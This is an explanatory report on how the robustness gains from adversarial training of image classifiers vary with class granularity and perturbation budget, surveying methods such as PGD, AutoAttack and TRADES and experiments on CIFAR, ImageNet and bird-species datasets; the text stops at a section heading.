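# How the robustness gains of adversarial training vary with class granularity and perturbation size

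## What are adversarial training, a perturbation budget and class granularity?

Adversarial training is a way to make image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bird" or "truck". Someone who can inspect the network can make it misclassify a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Standard training uses only ordinary pictures, while adversarial training uses pictures with alterations computed to mislead the network, each paired with its correct class. The perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, is the maximum size of those alterations. Class granularity is how finely the list of classes divides the pictures. Two species of sparrow, for example, are finer classes than "bird" and "truck".

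This report covers how the robustness gain from adversarial training depends on whether the classes are fine or coarse, and how it changes as the perturbation budget grows. The gain is accuracy under attack after adversarial training minus that after standard training. The question matters most where a misclassification can hurt someone. A car's vision system has to make coarse distinctions, such as between a pedestrian and a lamp post, and fine ones, such as between two speed limits. OpenAI has named autonomous vehicles as a possible target for adversarial examples. Robustness measured on ten very different classes may be a poor guide to the robustness of a system that has to separate classes that look nearly alike.

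### The panda, and how to measure a change

The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a pattern too faint for a person to see to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture.

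The pattern came from the same calculus used to train the network. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and on the gradient of that loss, which shows how to adjust the network's internal weights to reduce the loss. The gradient can also be calculated for the pixels, where it shows whether brightening or darkening each one would increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes do so much damage. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε × m × n. No input changes by more than ε, but n can exceed a hundred thousand in a photograph, so the small changes can add up to a large one.

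A perturbation budget limits the size of the whole change to an image, which researchers mostly measure with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l-infinity budget lets an attacker change every pixel a little. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An attacker can spread an l2 budget thinly across the image or concentrate it on one patch.

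A typical digital image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows each colour value to go up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 100 can end up between 92 and 108. The change to the panda image was only one level. The same budget of 8/255 also appears in papers as 0.031 or 8.

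Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested published defences. Its main budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the l2 budget. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the paper used budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and 3 in l2. An l2 distance of 3 is small compared with the distance between two unrelated pictures, which the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts at about 130 for typical ImageNet images.

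### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct class, θ the network's weights, L the loss, δ the change to the picture, and E the average over the data distribution D. The inner problem is to find the permitted change to each picture that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. When ε is zero, the inner problem disappears, leaving standard training.

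Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, they let each pixel value change by up to eight levels and took seven steps of two levels each.

1. Start each picture at a random point within the budget. Suppose one colour value is 100 in the original and starts at 105.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, and move each value two levels in whichever direction raises the loss. The 105 becomes 107.
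3. Project, which means pulling back any value that has left the permitted range. If the next step takes 107 to 109, the value returns to 108, because 109 is nine levels from the original. Values must also stay between 0 and 255. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until the seven steps are complete.
4. Update the weights so as to lower the loss on the finished pictures, using their original, correct classes.

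Only the last of these changes the network. The first three are simply an attack on the network as it stands at that moment, and the next batch faces a fresh attack on the new weights. In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, the attack repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right).$$

Danskin's theorem guarantees that lowering the loss at one attacked picture also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Real networks violate both conditions, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks won't find a much worse change, but it doesn't rule out a rare one that gradients fail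 to reach.

Adversarial training somewhat lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered pictures. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that part of this loss may be unavoidable. They constructed a simple artificial task with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones. A classifier can reach near-perfect accuracy on this task only by combining the weak features, but a small perturbation can reverse them all.

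Adversarial training is also slow. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe it as typically more than ten times slower than standard training. Single-step training avoids most of this slowdown by using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example by taking one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. This works tolerably well at small budgets, because the loss is close to linear over such short distances. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets the network overfits to the narrow set of examples that one step can produce and shows no robustness to PGD. So if robustness collapses at a large budget after single-step training, the cause may be the training method rather than the budget.

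The other common variant is TRADES, from the same paper by Zhang and colleagues. Its loss has one term that rewards correct answers on clean pictures and a second that penalises differences between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of a picture. The weight on the second term controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

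### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. The measured score is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because an attack can miss a harmful change that exists, and the picture then still counts as correctly classified. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

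More steps don't always make an attack stronger. If a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.7% accuracy against their cross-entropy attack but only 40.2% once they added other attacks.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

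AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One defence fell from 31.4% to zero, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. AutoAttack soon became a common way to evaluate defences. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

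Croce and Hein retested two of the training methods on both CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The original papers had overstated robustness by 2.5 and 4.6 points on CIFAR-10, and by 5.1 and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100. Two methods are too few to establish a rule, but when a comparison of fine and coarse classes relies on a weak attack, a difference in how badly the attack fails could be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

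### Three meanings of granularity

"Granularity" is a less precise term than "budget" and can mean three things. It can refer to the level in a hierarchy of labels. For example, "oak" is a fine label and "tree" is the coarse label above it. Oak and maple share that coarse label, so they are sibling classes. Granularity can also refer to the number of classes, in which case a thousand-way problem is finer than a ten-way one whatever the classes are. Or it can refer to how alike the classes look.

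Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, turned visual likeness into a number. They passed each picture through a network that had already learned from ImageNet and took its internal features, a list of numbers describing the picture, as coordinates. For each class they picked the most central picture. Then, for every picture i, they ranked these central pictures by distance and noted the rank R_i of the picture's own class. With n pictures and k classes the score is

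$$1-\frac{k}{n(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{R_i}\right).$$

If every picture lies closest to the centre of its own class, all the ranks are 1 and the score is 1, the coarsest possible. The more often other classes get in between, the closer the score comes to 0, the finest. (The scale runs against intuition: low means fine.)

The three meanings often change together. When Cui and colleagues split the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100 one at a time into 100 fine ones, the score fell steadily. But the meanings can also conflict. The same researchers took ten species from CUB-200, a standard "fine-grained" benchmark of photographs of 200 bird species. These ten look so different from one another that the subset scores as coarser than CIFAR-10, whose classes include cats, dogs and trucks. The ten birds are therefore finer than CIFAR-10 by label level, equal by number of classes, and coarser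 by looks. The researchers could extend the subset to 46 species before it became as fine as CIFAR-10. Conversely, "cat" and "dog" are high-level labels, but they scored among the most fine-grained pairs in the CIFAR data.

A weakness of the likeness score is that it depends on the features used to compute it. With features learned from ImageNet, one collection of dog breeds looks comparatively coarse and one of North American birds comparatively fine, but features learned from wildlife photographs make the dogs finer and the birds coarser. Distance between features also differs from class separation, which is the distance between pictures of different classes in the norm that the budget uses. The score is also close to a measure of difficulty, since it correlated with ordinary classification accuracy at 0.998 across CIFAR-10 and the relabelled versions of CIFAR-100. If classes that are finer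 by this score turn out to be less robust, the reason may be that they are harder to classify.

### The image datasets

Six collections supply much of the evidence on general images. Cui and colleagues give their sizes; the last column is a simple division.

| Dataset | What the classes are | Classes | Training images | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | broad kinds of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
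| CIFAR-100 | varied objects, plants and animals | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| ImageNet | objects and animals, including many dog breeds | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | about 1,280 |
| CUB-200 | bird species | 200 | 5,994 | about 30 |
| Stanford Cars | makes and models of car | 196 | 8,144 | about 42 |
| iNaturalist-2017 | species in nature photographs | 5,089 | 579,184 | about 114 |

CIFAR-100 is the most convenient of these for studying granularity, because every picture has both a fine and a coarse label. Its 100 fine classes are grouped into 20 coarse classes of five each, so a researcher can change the labels while keeping the pictures fixed. However, switching between fine and coarse labels also changes the number of classes. ImageNet mixes coarse and fine distinctions, since it includes both objects that look nothing alike and breeds that most people would confuse. The per-class figures for iNaturalist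 are averages over classes of very uneven size, some with only a few pictures.

The differences in the last column make it risky to compare one dataset with another. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per bird species, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, and adversarial training may need more data than standard training, as Tsipras and colleagues noted. A poor result on CUB-200 could therefore come from the similarity of the species or just from the shortage of images.

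## How should a robustness gain be compared between fine and coarse classes?

A classifier that distinguishes bird species usually has lower clean accuracy than one that only distinguishes birds from trucks, so it has less accuracy to lose under attack and adversarial training has less to recover. The same experiment can therefore show a larger gain for coarse classes under one measure and for fine classes under another. The comparison also depends on whether both scores come from the same images and the same network, and on what counts as a successful attack at each level.

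### Four measures of the gain

For one task and one test budget, let p be the robust accuracy of the standard network and q that of the adversarially trained network. Let n be the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network, and let c be the accuracy of giving the same answer to every picture. With k equally common classes, c is 1/k.

- The absolute gain is q − p, in percentage points.
- The relative gain is (q − p)/p, which compares the improvement with the starting point.
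- The gain above chance is q − max(p, c), which leaves out any accuracy that a constant answer would also have earned.
- The share of clean accuracy kept under attack is q/n.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 10-class and a 100-class task. The experiments used CLIP, a network that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. One version of CLIP was adversarially trained on ImageNet at 1/255, using an existing method called TeCoA, and then tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without training on either. The robust accuracies below are for 20 steps of PGD at 1/255, and the last four rows are calculated from the first two.

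| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, before and after | 88.6%, 75.9% | 62.3%, 46.3% |
| Robust accuracy, before and after | 10.6%, 60.1% | 4.9%, 34.2% |
| Absolute gain | 49.5 points | 29.3 points |
| Relative gain | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Gain above chance | 49.5 points | 29.3 points |
| Share of clean accuracy kept, before and after | 12%, 79% | 8%, 74% |

The robustness gain is far larger on CIFAR-10 in absolute terms but larger on CIFAR-100 in relative terms. The share of clean accuracy kept rises almost equally, by 67 points on CIFAR-10 and 66 on CIFAR-100.

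A decomposition by Zhang and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. It splits a network's error under attack into its error on clean images and its "boundary error", the share of images that it classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can make it misclassify. Before adversarial training, CLIP had a boundary error of 78 points on CIFAR-10 and 57 on CIFAR-100, since it classified fewer CIFAR-100 images correctly to begin with. Adversarial training removed about 80% of the boundary error on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100. It also lowered clean accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. So most of the 20-point difference in absolute gain comes from the lower starting accuracy on the harder task, and training was about equally good at protecting the images that CLIP could already classify.

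Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, argued against comparing plain differences for this reason. They divided accuracy under attack by accuracy without it, and averaged the result over a range of budgets. A network with 80% clean accuracy that averages 20% over the range scores 0.25, and a network whose accuracy never drops under attack scores 1. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for networks with heavily compressed weights, uses the same ratio at single budgets to compare models with different clean accuracy. However, a network can improve its ratio by getting worse on clean images. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" keeps 100% of its clean accuracy under any attack. Averaging over budgets also hides any change in ranking between small and large budgets.

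The relative gain stops being useful once an attack reduces the standard network's accuracy to almost zero. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, attacked a standard CIFAR-100 network at 8/255. Its accuracy was 0.01% after 20 steps of PGD and 0.00% after 100 steps, while their adversarially trained network's accuracy was 21.4% and 20.9%. The relative gain for the same two networks is therefore more than 2,000 with the shorter attack and infinite with the longer one.

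Chance matters most when there are very few classes. Zhang and colleagues gave an artificial example in which points on a line alternate between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. A classifier that gets every clean point right has a robust accuracy of zero, because every point lies within ε of the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50%, because no attack can change its answer. A rise from zero to 50% on a two-class task may therefore involve no learning.

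Correcting for chance can reverse the result of a comparison. Ma and colleagues grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. At 8/255, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the ten fine classes from zero to 47.7%. Against an attack that had to turn an animal into a vehicle or vice versa, it raised accuracy from zero to 72.0%. The absolute gain is larger for the coarse classes, but always answering "animal" would be right for 60% of the pictures, so the gain above chance is 12 points for the coarse classes and 37.7 for the fine ones. Kunhardt and colleagues warned that their ratio has the same problem when one task has two classes and the other has ten. The correction is small for CIFAR-100, where chance is 5% for the 20 coarse labels and 1% for the 100 fine ones.

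No single measure is enough for every comparison. The absolute gain is the easiest to interpret if it is reported with the clean accuracy and the standard network's robust accuracy, because readers can calculate the other measures from those figures and the class sizes.

### Different datasets, separate models or one model

The simplest experiment compares a coarse dataset with a fine one, for example CIFAR-10 with CUB-200. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) makes this kind of comparison across five datasets of different size and granularity, normalising accuracy on each against that dataset's own standard classifier. This accounts for differences in clean accuracy but not for others, such as the number of images per class, which is about 750 in one of the five datasets and about 340 in another. The number can also vary widely within a single dataset, as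 in iNaturalist-H, a collection of 1,010 species with between 13 and 352 images each, used in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021).

Resolution is another confound, because a budget of 8/255 allows a larger total change to a larger image. The budget allows an l2 distance of about 12.2 on a 224 × 224 image, a common input size for bird and car datasets, compared with 1.74 on a CIFAR image. A poor result on birds could therefore come from the extra pixels, similar species or too few training images. The CLIP comparison avoids the problems of resolution and too few training images, since both CIFAR datasets have the same resolution and CLIP's adversarial training used neither. The two datasets still differ in their images, clean accuracy and chance level.

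A second design trains two networks on the same images, one with fine labels and one with coarse labels. With CIFAR-100, this fixes the resolution, content and total number of images. But each coarse class has 2,500 training images while each fine class has 500, and the chance level and clean accuracy differ. The two networks also train against different attacks. For example, the fine-label network may train on an oak image altered to be classified as a maple. That alteration would not work against the coarse-label network, because both are labeled as trees.

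Kunhardt and colleagues changed the task without changing the number of classes. They blended each CIFAR-10 photograph equally with a handwritten digit, then trained some networks to name the object and others to name the digit. The choice of task affected robustness even though both tasks had ten classes and nearly the same image statistics, which is good evidence that the labels themselves matter. However, they used only the single-step FGSM attack and did not train adversarially, so the experiment can't show which task would gain more from adversarial training.

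Ma and colleagues came close to the second design with real fine and coarse labels by training a separate coarse-label network on CIFAR-100. But that network was one component of a larger system and had 4.9 million weights, while the ordinary fine-label network they compared the system with had 25.6 million. A clean experiment would use the same architecture for both networks.

The third design trains networks on fine labels only and scores each network twice, once by fine class and once by coarse class. An oak classified as a maple is wrong at the fine level but right at the coarse level. Both scores use the same pictures, the same number of images per class and the same network weights. Chance accuracy is still higher at the coarse level, and so is clean accuracy, since a correct fine label always implies a correct coarse one. The main limitation is that the design doesn't measure how robust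 a network would be if it were trained only to recognise trees.

### How one model's two gains are related

Under the third design, the difference between the coarse gain and the fine gain follows a simple identity. Take one network and one budget, and consider every prediction that an attacker could produce for a given picture, including the prediction for the unaltered picture. There are three possibilities:

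1. The network always gives the correct fine label. Call the share of such pictures a.
2. The network always gives a label from the correct coarse class, but the attacker can make it choose a wrong sibling. Call this share b.
3. The attacker can move the prediction out of the coarse class.

Fine robust accuracy F is a, and coarse robust accuracy C is a + b. Let S(ε) be the difference C(ε) − F(ε), which equals b. It is the share of pictures that an attack can push to a wrong sibling but not out of the coarse class. Writing "adv" for the adversarially trained network and "std" for the standard one, and rearranging the terms, gives

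$$(C_{adv}-C_{std})-(F_{adv}-F_{std})=(C_{adv}-F_{adv})-(C_{std}-F_{std})=S_{adv}-S_{std}.$$

The coarse gain is larger than the fine gain exactly when adversarial training increases the share of pictures on which an attacker can cause only a sibling mistake. The following invented figures show how the perturbation size can change which gain is larger.

| Invented figures | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
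| Standard network, fine and coarse | 20%, 45% | 0%, 1% |
| S of the standard network | 25 points | 1 point |
| Adversarially trained network, fine and coarse | 52%, 70% | 25%, 43% |
| S of the adversarially trained network | 18 points | 18 points |
| Fine gain | 32 points | 25 points |
| Coarse gain | 25 points | 42 points |
| Coarse gain minus fine gain | −7 points | 17 points |

Adversarial training helps fine labels more at 1/255 and coarse labels more at 8/255. The adversarially trained network has the same S at both budgets, so the reversal comes from the standard network. At the small budget, an attacker can often make the standard network mistake an oak for a maple but can't make it mistake the oak for a truck. The standard network therefore gets many coarse labels right, which leaves less for adversarial training to add. At the large budget, the attacker can make the standard network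 mistake almost any image for any class, so it loses this advantage on coarse labels.

If an attack reduces the standard network's coarse accuracy to zero, then its fine accuracy and S are also zero. Because S can't be negative, the coarse gain must then be at least as large as the fine gain, whatever adversarial training does. A larger coarse gain in a single fine-label model at 8/255 may therefore show little more than the collapse of the standard network's accuracy. The fine gain could be larger only at budgets where the standard network's coarse accuracy stays above zero.

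### Why coarse robustness needs a coarse-level attack

The identity holds for true robust accuracies, but researchers can only estimate these by attacking the network. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and the easiest wrong label is often a sibling. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that 90.6% of adversarial examples made from pictures of organisms were classified as another organism. If the wrong labels were random, the figure would be about 41%, because 410 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are organisms. For the 123 classes of domesticated animals, 83.5% of the adversarial examples were given another label from the same group, compared with about 12% for random labels.

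If a researcher scores these pictures at the coarse level, mistaking one fine class for another in the same coarse class counts as correct. But the attack was not designed to change the coarse class, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that an attack designed to change it would also fail.

Ma and colleagues therefore defined a hierarchical adversarial example as an adversarial example whose wrong fine label belongs to a different coarse class from the correct one. As with any adversarial example, the network must classify the original picture correctly and the altered picture incorrectly, and the two pictures must look the same to a person, which in practice means that the alteration stays within the budget.

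To search for such examples, they turned PGD into a coarse-level attack. For an oak in CIFAR-100, the attack works like this:

1. List every fine label outside "trees". There are 95.
2. Pick one, such as "rocket", start at a random point within the budget, and take PGD steps that make the network more confident in "rocket", projecting back into the budget after each step.
3. If the network now answers "rocket", stop and count the attack as successful. Otherwise start again with the next label.
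4. If all 95 labels fail, count the picture as robust at the coarse level.

This takes a lot of computation, and Ma and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 of the CIFAR-100 test pictures. CIFAR-10 has at most six labels to try, and its results depend heavily on the attack. Under untargeted PGD at 8/255, the standard network predicted the right coarse class for 79.7% of pictures and the adversarially trained network for 87.4%, a coarse gain of 7.7 points. Under the coarse-level attack, the scores were zero and 72.0%, a gain of 72 points. The fine gain was 47.7 points. Adversarial training therefore seems to help mainly with fine distinctions when coarse robustness is measured with untargeted PGD, which is the wrong attack for that purpose. The coarse-level attack shows that the absolute gain is larger at the coarse level.

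A weak attack can also make a poor training method look good. Ma and colleagues added a penalty for coarse mistakes to the loss used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised coarse accuracy against untargeted PGD from 84.1% to 87.4%, but lowered it against the coarse-level attack from 77.4% to 22.3%. With the penalty, fine accuracy against untargeted PGD was 38.3%, but fine accuracy against the strongest possible attack can't be above 22.3%, because any picture that keeps its fine label also keeps its coarse one. Untargeted PGD must therefore have missed many fine mistakes as well. A careful evaluation would run both attacks and count a picture as robust at the fine level only if both fail.

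*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) described an attack restricted to labels outside the original's semantic group, contrary to Ma and colleagues' claim that all earlier work had treated every misclassification alike. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) pairs a coarse attack with one that changes only the fine label. In one example, the coarse attack shifts the network's attention from a car to the person inside it, and the label changes from "vehicle" to "clothes". The fine attack changes an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, into a jay. A successful fine attack doesn't by itself put a picture into S, because a coarse attack on the same picture must also fail.

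Many label sets have more than two levels. The species in iNaturalist-H belong to a tree that runs up through genus and family to kingdom. Jeanneret and colleagues designed attacks that aim for mistakes at a chosen height in this tree. They measured severity by the height of the lowest group that contains both the true and the predicted species, averaged over the mistakes. Their most severe attack, which targets the higher groups directly, caused mistakes between 0.86 and 1.67 levels worse than those of ordinary PGD, but it succeeded on fewer pictures. Robustness can therefore differ between levels of the tree, and a single "coarse" score depends on which level the researcher chooses.

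Another way to measure coarse robustness is by distance. Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues, in *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, looked for the smallest change η that moves a network's prediction h out of its present coarse class. If T is the grouping of labels and S_T(m) is the set of fine labels that share a coarse class with m, then for a picture x with predicted label m they define

$$\eta_m(x;T)=\arg\min_{\eta}\{\|\eta\|_p : h(x+\eta)\notin S_{T(m)}\}.$$

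For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the average l2 change needed to produce any new label was 0.149. Averages were taken over the pictures with each predicted label, and then over the labels. The average change needed to leave a group was 0.216 when the classes were grouped into animals, planes and ships, and cars and trucks, and 0.171 when they were grouped arbitrarily by class number. Leaving a group can't take a smaller change than producing a new label, because it also changes the label. The difference between the two groupings is more informative, because it shows that grouping by meaning gave more protection than grouping arbitrarily.

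This measure has two limits for comparing gains. First, it starts from the predicted label rather than the true one, so a truck that the network confidently classifies as a bird can count as robust. Second, it gives a single average distance, whereas robust accuracy at a budget ε corresponds to the share of pictures whose distance exceeds ε. Two networks with the same average distance can have very different shares at 1/255 and at 8/255. Alkhouri and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks.

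Attacks, and the distances they find, can only overestimate robustness. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) instead gives a mathematical guarantee of coarse robustness. The user lists "affinity sets" of labels that the network may confuse, such as leopard and jaguar, or the five members of each coarse class in CIFAR-100. A picture passes if, for some number k, the network's k highest-scoring labels stay the same under every perturbation within the budget and all belong to one affinity set. This is stricter than requiring the top label to stay in the coarse class. If an attacker can swap the top label between oak and maple while the second-highest label is sometimes "cloud", the picture may fail even though no attack can make "cloud" the top label. The share of pictures that pass is therefore a lower bound on how often the network's prediction stays within its coarse class,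 and a coarse-level attack gives an upper bound.

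## Are ordinarily trained networks easier to attack when the classes are finer?

Standard networks seem easier to attack when the classes are finer. In the most direct comparison, the change needed to alter a network's prediction was less than half as large for similar-looking bird species as for dissimilar ones. If the standard network scores lower on fine classes, the robustness gain there can be larger even when the adversarially trained networks are equally robust.

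### Similar and dissimilar classes

Cui and colleagues made this comparison with photographs from CUB-200. They used their likeness score, where a low value means finer classes, to choose three sets of 50 species: one hard to tell apart, one easy to tell apart, and one random.

They first scored every pair of species. For the easy set, they started with the highest-scoring pair and kept adding the species with the highest average score against those already chosen. They used a different method for the hard set because they wanted it to cover several groups of similar birds, such as sparrows and warblers. They started with 20 species that included the lowest-scoring pairs, then kept adding the species with the lowest score against any single member of the set. A bird in the hard set therefore tends to have at least one close lookalike, but it needn't resemble all the others.

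The researchers then took ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in a version already trained on ImageNet. They trained a copy of it further on each set and attacked the copies with DeepFool. This attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, by treating the boundaries between classes as flat, moving the picture to the nearest one, and repeating until the label changes. Cui and colleagues divided the l2 size of this change, r(x), by the l2 size of the picture x, and averaged over the set D of test pictures:

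$$\hat{\rho}_{adv}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\|\hat{r}(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

| Set of 50 species | Average change needed, as a share of the picture's size | Accuracy after at most five DeepFool steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | 0.95% | 1.07% |
| Random | 1.59% | 3.74% |
| Easy to tell apart | 2.16% | 6.94% |

The change needed for the easy set was about 2.3 times as large as for the hard set. This is better evidence than the accuracy after five steps, which partly reflects clean accuracy, and Cui and colleagues found that clean accuracy was much lower on the hard sets. The three sets have the same number of classes and come from the same collection, with about 30 training images per species, so the similarity of the species most likely caused the difference.

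However, the result partly follows from how the species were chosen. The likeness score used features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the attacked networks also started from one. Species that lie close together in a network's features will probably also lie close to the boundaries it learns. If a bird expert or an unrelated network had chosen the species, the difference might have been smaller.

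Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, also kept the number of classes fixed, but constructed their classes without using a network's features. They made three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class:

- In the "style" dataset, the classes were ten photo-editing filters plus the unedited original. Two pictures in different classes could show exactly the same scene.
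- In the "content" dataset, the classes were 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
- In the "band" dataset, every picture was random noise, and each class had its own range of pixel values: 0 to 23, 24 to 47, and so on.

The researchers expected robustness to rise with the ratio of the distance between pictures of different classes to the distance between pictures of the same class. This ratio is lowest for the filters and highest for the bands. Accuracy under attack followed the same order, and it fell when the researchers made the bands overlap. The result for the bands is unsurprising, since an attacker would have to shift the average pixel by about 12 levels to make a picture as bright as the midpoint between two neighbouring bands. The comparison of filters with ImageNet categories is more useful. The researchers chose categories that gave similar clean accuracy, so greater difficulty in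 classifying the filters cannot easily explain their lower robustness. But a filter changes the colours of a whole picture, which is unlike the difference between two sparrows. The researchers deliberately used only FGSM, the single-step attack, because a stronger attack might have hidden the differences between the networks.

### The number of classes

Fine-grained datasets usually have more classes, and more similar ones. An attacker only has to move an input across the nearest decision boundary, and each added class can create a nearer one. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) formalizes this argument with a bound under which attacks get easier as the number of equally common classes grows.

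Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, tested how the number of classes affects standard networks. They trained networks on progressively larger groups of classes from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (digits from photographed house numbers). They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small l2 change that causes a mistake. They scored each network only on pictures it had classified correctly before the attack, so lower clean accuracy couldn't by itself lower the score.

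Robustness declined on all three datasets as the number of classes grew, though not smoothly. Sun and colleagues plotted the decline but didn't quantify it.

At least two other causes are possible. First, each added class brought its own training images. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the classes fixed and found that a standard network's robustness first fell as they added training data, then rose once there was a great deal of it. Second, they added the classes in their standard numerical order. CIFAR-10 begins with aeroplanes and cars, which look very different, and doesn't include both cats and dogs until there are six classes. The larger groups therefore included classes that look more alike, as well as more classes overall.

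Li and colleagues dealt with the first problem in an experiment on MNIST. They trained nine networks, starting with the digits 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time up to all ten. They did this once with all the available images and once with a total of 10,000 images split equally among the digits. Accuracy under FGSM fell as the number of digits grew in both versions, so a growing training set can't be the whole explanation. Another advantage of MNIST is that clean accuracy is similar for two digits and for ten. But with the total fixed at 10,000, the number of images per digit fell from 5,000 to 1,000, and adding the digits in order again brought in lookalikes, such as 4 and 9.

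Using FGSM may also have made the networks with few classes look more robust. A single large step can overshoot the nearest boundary and leave the image in a region where the network's answer is almost arbitrary. Such an answer is right half the time with two digits and a tenth of the time with ten. Li and colleagues reported their results as curves, as Sun and colleagues did, so neither experiment gives a usable effect size.

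Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, came closer to isolating the effect of the number of classes. They kept the CIFAR-10 images fixed and merged labels to leave between two and ten classes. They repeated the experiment with 20 random class orders so that no single pair of similar classes could determine the result. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but going down to four or two made the networks clearly more robust. These networks were all adversarially trained, though, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinarily trained ones.

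None of these experiments shows that the number of classes affects how easy a standard network is to attack when similarity stays constant. The evidence that similarity has an effect is stronger, because the bird sets and the filter comparison both kept the number of classes fixed.

### Birds and their attributes

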